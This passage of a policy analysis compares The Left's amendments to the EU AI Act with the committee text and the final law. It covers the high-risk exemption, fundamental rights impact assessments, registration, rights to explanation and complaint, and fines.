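The committees' largest change to Article 6 went against The Left's position. A system listed in Annex III would be high-risk only if it also posed a significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights or, for critical infrastructure, to the environment.

The definition of "significant risk" gave providers limited help, because it described a risk that is significant as a result of its severity, intensity, probability, duration and effect on people. The committees told the Commission to publish guidelines with clearer cases before the Act entered into force.

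Providers that thought their system fell below the threshold had to send their reasons to the national supervisory authority, or to a new EU AI Office if they planned to sell in several countries. The authority had three months to object. Providers that misclassified a system and put it on sale before that deadline could be fined.

The condition came out of negotiations between the groups and addressed the EPP's and Renew's concern about overregulation. In December 2022, the Council had similarly proposed exempting listed systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Supporters had a reasonable case, since a list of uses inevitably includes some trivial tools.

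In September 2023 more than a hundred civil society organisations, including European Digital Rights, called the condition a loophole and asked for the Commission's original rule back. They objected mainly that it let developers decide whether the strict rules applied to their own products. They also expected legal uncertainty and different decisions in different countries. The notification procedure partly addressed this criticism, because an authority would learn of each claim. But if an understaffed authority missed the three-month deadline, the provider's own judgement would stand, at least until someone complained or the authority investigated.

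### A CV filter under each version

Under the proposal, software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates is high-risk because Annex III lists the screening and filtering of applications. The company selling the software prepares the documents, tests the system and carries out its own conformity assessment before putting it on sale.

The Left's first choice was to ban the software (amendments 1283 and 1341). If the ban failed, the software would be high-risk both under Annex III and as a system affecting employment. A notified body would have to approve it before sale, and amendment 1950 would let the public read the assessment.

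Under the committee text, the company first decides whether its software poses a significant risk. A tool that rejects most applicants before a person sees them almost certainly does, so the company then assesses its own product, as it would under the proposal. The risk is less clear if the software only copies degrees and dates into a table for a recruiter. The company could notify the authority that the risk is low, and the high-risk requirements would not apply if the authority agreed or did not reply. But if the software regularly misreads foreign qualifications, the recruiter may reject good candidates without knowing about the errors.

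### The final law and the delay of 2026

The final law keeps the exception but defines it more precisely. A system listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. It must also do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or prepare for an assessment. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The ranking software therefore remains high-risk, while the software that fills in a table may be exempt.

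Under the final law, the provider must document its reasons for using the exception, but authorities do not get three months to object before the product goes on sale, which makes the law weaker on this point than the committee text. The final law also dropped migration forecasting from Annex III, but kept an entry on detecting, recognising or identifying people at borders.

These rules do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission's reasons, quoted in the European Parliament's *Amendementen 25* (2026), included late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision and conformity assessment. Providers do need standards to know what compliance involves, but the delay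 leaves people assessed by AI for hiring, credit or welfare without the protections for another sixteen months.

Konečná tabled amendments to this revision too, but not for The Left, because she has sat outside any political group since the 2024 election. In amendment 30, which she signed alone, she proposed deleting a recital on "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business. The Commission wanted to give them some of the relief that the Act already gave smaller providers. Stefano Cavedagna, of the right-wing party Brothers of Italy, also objected to treating the two kinds of company alike, because he thought it would put smaller firms at a disadvantage, but he proposed limiting the relief to particular provisions instead of deleting the recital.

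## Impact assessments, explanations and redress

The proposal put most duties on providers and gave affected people no way to challenge a decision. A jobseeker who suspected a faulty ranking tool had kept her from getting an interview had no right under it even to find out whether the employer had used one. Data-protection law offered some help, but its main rule on automated decisions may not apply once a human takes part.

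Relying on providers also left a gap, because they do not know how their systems will be used. A company that writes fraud-detection software does not know which benefit claimants a city will run it on, or whether anyone will answer the phone when a wrongly flagged person calls.

Benifei and Tudorache's draft report of April 2022 filled part of this gap before The Left tabled its amendments. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report*, a joint statement by campaign organisations, the draft added a right to complain to a national authority and seek a remedy. It also required users to tell people when a high-risk system made or helped to make decisions about them, and required public authorities to register their use of such systems. The draft had no right to an explanation and no fundamental rights impact assessment, although Benifei criticised the Commission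 two months later for leaving the assessment out.

### The assessment in amendment 2085

Amendment 2085, which Parltrack reproduces, applied to every user of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. Before using the system, the user would have to write down its purpose, where it would run and for how long, and check that it was lawful. The user would then describe its likely effects on fundamental rights, marginalised groups, the environment and the public interest. For each harm, the user would have to set out a remedy and estimate how well it would work.

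The user then had to notify the national authorities and other interested parties, such as equality bodies, consumer agencies, trade unions and data-protection authorities, and give them six weeks to comment. If the system posed a particular risk to one group, the user also had to notify organisations that represented it. The user could not use the system if it could not find adequate remedies. If it went ahead, it had to publish the results in the EU's public database and carry out a new assessment for each new deployment.

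Amendment 2083 added a preliminary step that required the user to name the categories of people the system was likely to affect. For example, a city that bought fraud-detection software might have to identify groups such as claimants with irregular incomes before asking anyone to speak for them.

The committees adopted much of this as Article 29a, which the European Parliament's report sets out.

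| Point | Amendments 2083 and 2085 | Article 29a of the committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | Users of all Annex III systems | The same, except for critical infrastructure |
| Purpose, place and duration | Required | Required, in the same words |
| People affected | Separate duty to name them | Part of the assessment |
| Lawfulness | EU and national law, including accessibility rules and the Act itself | EU and national law on fundamental rights |
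| Effects on rights | Likely effects, including indirect ones | Reasonably foreseeable effects |
| Disadvantaged groups | Specific risks and any increase in inequality | Specific risks |
| Environment | Foreseeable effects, including energy use | Reasonably foreseeable harm |
| Other harm to the public interest | Required | Absent |
| Remedies | Clear steps and their likely effectiveness | A detailed plan, with arrangements for oversight, complaints and redress |
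| No remedy found | No use | No use; the user informs the provider and the authority |
| Outside comment | Six weeks, for all users | Six weeks, but voluntary for small and medium-sized firms |
| Publication | Results, by all users | A summary, by public authorities and gatekeepers |
| Repetition | Every new deployment | First use, and again if the assessment no longer holds |

The impact assessment requirement was one of the closest matches to a major demand of The Left, but the committees weakened it in two important ways, the first of which concerned publication. Most banks, landlords and private employers could have kept their assessments private because they were not gatekeepers, the very large platform companies that the EU regulates under its Digital Markets Act. Neither version required an authority to approve the assessment, so outside criticism was the main check on a user's judgement.

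The second difference was the condition for going ahead. The Left asked for adequate remedies, while the committees asked for a detailed plan, so under the committees' text a thorough plan for a weak remedy might have been enough. However, the committees required authorities investigating a system to take into account a user's failure to find a plan, whereas Amendment 2085 only allowed them to.

The committees' significant-risk condition also narrowed the duty, because a listed system that did not meet the condition was not high-risk and needed no assessment. The Left's amendment 1434 would instead have used an assessment to help decide whether a system was high-risk.

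### Cost, overlap and legal uncertainty

A duty on users reaches far more organisations than a duty on developers. *Fundamental rights impact assessments under the EU AI Act* (2024), an article on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, points out that most organisations deploy AI systems rather than develop them. Many of these users are schools or small firms without a legal department. The Left's version would have been hard on them because it also required them to check whether the product complied with the Act, which was the provider's job. It also did not define "new deployment", so a school authority might have had to wait another six weeks each time it introduced the same software in another school.

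Avaaz (2023), a campaign organisation, replied that assessments would save users significant sums by avoiding litigation and brand damage. This is plausible for a bank or a large employer, but less convincing for a user who is unlikely to be sued, for instance because the people affected have never heard of the system.

The committees responded by exempting small and medium-sized firms from the consultation, but not from the assessment itself. This reduced costs for the firms least able to afford them, but a firm's size is a poor guide to how many people it affects. For example, a recruitment agency with forty employees can screen tens of thousands of applicants.

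Critics also objected that users already had to carry out data-protection impact assessments when their handling of personal data was likely to put people's rights at high risk. AWO (2023), a data-rights consultancy and law firm, replied in a legal opinion that a new regime could improve on the limitations of those assessments and that any overlap was easy to resolve. It also rejected the idea that the provider's own risk management made a user's assessment unnecessary, because a provider could not fully assess how a system might endanger rights once someone else was using it. It added that the Act's rules on reporting and market surveillance dealt with risks only after they had materialised.

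The overlap is a reason to combine the two assessments, as both The Left and the committees proposed, rather than to drop one. But the committees combined them badly, because Article 29 required users to publish a summary of the data-protection assessment, while Article 29a required them to publish the assessment itself as an addendum. A private company that did not have to publish even a summary of its fundamental rights assessment could not have known how much of its data-protection assessment to publish.

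### Where the drafts came from

In November 2021, 123 civil society organisations published a statement with nine recommendations for the Act. The later statement on AlgorithmWatch's website called for users to assess and publish a system's likely impact on fundamental rights, the environment and the broader public interest, and to explain how they would reduce the harm. Amendment 2085 contains all of these elements. The statement also called for a right to explanation and a public record of all AI used by public authorities, which match amendments 2391 and 2256.

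The statement lists demands, not draft articles, so the match shows a shared programme but does not prove that The Left copied campaigners' wording. The amendments seem to have had more than one drafter. Amendments 1810 and 2084 use "affectees" for the people concerned, while 2083, 2085 and 2391 use "natural persons". Amendment 2614, on the database, still contains the placeholder "Article xx".

The Left was not the only group in Parliament that wanted an assessment before use. The Socialists and several others had backed one in the June 2022 debate. Agence Europe's *High risk AI systems, co-rapporteurs discuss inclusion of a fundamental rights impact* reported that by 11 January 2023 the lead negotiators were discussing an assessment that covered geographical scope, risks to particular groups, environmental impact and compliance with existing law. All four elements appear in Amendment 2085,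 but the negotiators may have taken them from another group's text.

### A public record of who uses what

The proposal's database would have listed high-risk products but not the organisations using them, so a resident could not have used it to find out whether her city had bought a welfare-scoring system.

Amendment 2251 required all users of Annex III systems to register each use. Amendment 2256 went further for public authorities, which would have had to register every AI system they used, whatever its risk. Amendment 2626 listed what an entry should contain, including the people affected and the results of the impact assessment.

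The committees required public authorities, those acting on their behalf and gatekeepers to register high-risk uses. Other users could register voluntarily. Since the draft report already covered public authorities, the main gain during the negotiations was the inclusion of gatekeepers. The Left's wider demands failed. A register of every AI system in government would have included many translation tools and spam filters, but it would also have shown systems that a public body had wrongly treated as low-risk.

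### What a rejected applicant could do

Amendment 2391 gave people the right to know that they had been exposed to a high-risk system, or to one covered by the transparency rules, and to have decisions that affected them explained on request. Amendment 1810 went further for high-risk systems. A jobseeker, for example, could get an explanation from both the employer and the developer, and talk to the person responsible for overseeing the system. She would receive written reasons and, if she was not satisfied, could ask for a review and get a reasoned reply within a week.

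Most of this procedure came from the Commission's own December 2021 proposal on platform work, which offered it to people such as couriers and drivers whose work is managed through an app. The Left extended it to everyone. That created practical problems, because a developer may never have seen the application it would have to explain, and an employer with 5,000 applicants would have to give each of them written reasons whether or not they asked.

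The committees required users to tell people about the system, its purpose and their right to an explanation. Under Article 68c, the jobseeker could then ask the employer to explain the system's role, the main parameters of the decision and the input data. The input data could be especially useful, since it might show that the software had misread her foreign degree. But the article applied only to high-risk systems and to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and other laws could restrict it. The article gave her no right to a meeting or a review, so she might learn about the mistake without any right under the Act to have it corrected.

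The right to complain was less contentious because the draft report already included it. Amendment 2776 gave this right to "every citizen", which was odd wording for a group so concerned with migrants, since many of them are not citizens. Article 68a gave it to all natural persons and groups of them, and so covered asylum seekers. Article 68b added a right to challenge the authority's decision in court, or to go to court if the authority did not handle the complaint or report on it within three months.

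These rights let people take the regulator to court. Amendment 2813 would also have let affected people demand that the user stop using an unlawful system, and seek an injunction against the user if they feared further breaches. The committees left this out. Their closest provision was Article 68d, which added the Act to the EU's law on representative actions. That law lets approved organisations seek injunctions and compensation on behalf of consumers, so it might help borrowers but probably not employees.

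The results of The Left's other proposals were mixed:

- **Unlawful systems:** Amendment 2390 gave people a right not to be subject to prohibited or non-compliant AI. The committees did not adopt it as a right of its own, although breaches remained a ground for complaint.
- **Fiduciary duty:** Amendment 2084 obliged providers and users to act in the interest of the people affected, much as a trustee must. The committees left it out. An employer can treat fifty applicants fairly, but it cannot act in the interest of all fifty when it has one job to give.
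- **Redress by design:** Amendment 1125 defined this as procedures, built in from the design phase, for detecting wrong predictions and correcting their consequences. The committees did not adopt the definition, but Article 29a made users plan for complaints and redress.
- **Whistleblowers:** Amendment 766 declared that EU whistleblower protection applied fully to people such as engineers and auditors who learn of breaches. The committees' recital 84c repeats nearly all of it word for word, and Article 68e applied the protection to reports of breaches of the Act.

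### Employers and the right to strike

Under amendment 2034, employers that used AI to monitor staff had to consult trade unions, make sure workers knew about the systems and have a person review decisions that could affect workers. Employers also had to check workplace AI for discrimination every year.

The committees adopted the consultation and information requirements but not the human review or the annual check. Their version did, however, cover every high-risk system at work, not just those used for monitoring. Employers had to consult workers' representatives "with a view to reaching an agreement" but could go ahead if the talks failed, which explains Konečná's complaint in plenary that the text allowed monitoring without consent.

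Amendments 900 and 901 stated that the Act did not affect national labour law, collective bargaining or the right to strike. Amendment 901 closely follows a clause in the EU's 2018 law on posted workers. According to the European Parliament's voting list, all four of The Left's regular signatories tabled both amendments, which would fall if compromise 6 passed. Nearly all of their wording appears in the committees' recital 2d, but recitals create no rights by themselves, so the text survived with less legal force.

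### Fines

The proposal set maximum fines at three levels, each a fixed sum or, for companies, a share of worldwide annual turnover if that was higher. The Left proposed raising the percentages, but not the fixed sums, in amendments 2835, 2850 and 2856.

| Breach | Proposal | The Left | Committee text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €30 million or 6% | €30 million or 10% | €40 million or 7% |
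| Rules on training data | €30 million or 6% | €30 million or 10% | €20 million or 4% |
| Most other duties | €20 million or 4% | €20 million or 7% | €10 million or 2% |
| False information to authorities | €10 million or 2% | €10 million or 4% | €5 million or 1% |

On fines, the committees moved slightly towards The Left for prohibited practices and away from it for nearly everything else. If a company with a turnover of €10 billion broke the rules on human oversight, the maximum fine would have been €400 million under the proposal, €700 million under The Left's amendment and €200 million under the committee text. Fines based on turnover matter little to public authorities, which have none. The committees told each member state to set its own rules on fining them.

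### Articles 27, 85 and 86

The Council's position had not included an impact assessment, so Parliament had to defend the assessment in the final negotiations. More than sixty organisations, including Amnesty International and Access Now, wrote to the negotiators in support of it on 28 September 2023, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, some sixty organisations call for mandatory impact assessments*.

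The duty to carry out an impact assessment remained in the final Act as Article 27, but it applies to fewer users: public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer does not have to assess its hiring software. It only has to inform workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system on them.

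The assessment still covers the people affected, the risks to them, human oversight and what the user will do if something goes wrong. It no longer covers the environment, and the law drops the six-week consultation and the ban on using a system whose harms the user cannot mitigate. The user sends the results to the market surveillance authority on a standard form. In its current wording, Article 27 lets users refer to relevant parts of their data-protection assessment, which avoids most of the duplication. Public authorities must register their use of most high-risk systems with a summary of the findings, but entries on policing and migration go into a non-public part of the database. Like other duties for Annex III systems, Article 27 does not apply until December 2027. The 2024 law's list of maximum fines omits it, so each member state sets the penalty for skipping an assessment.

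Article 85 of the Act lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach. This is wider than the committee text because the complainant need not be affected by the system, so a campaign group can complain too. But the Act omits the committee text's duty on the authority to report on a complaint's progress and the right to take an inactive authority to court.

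Article 86 keeps the right to an explanation for most Annex III systems. Users must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but they no longer have to disclose the input data. If the software misreads an applicant's foreign degree, she may therefore learn that it ranked her low without finding out about the mistake.
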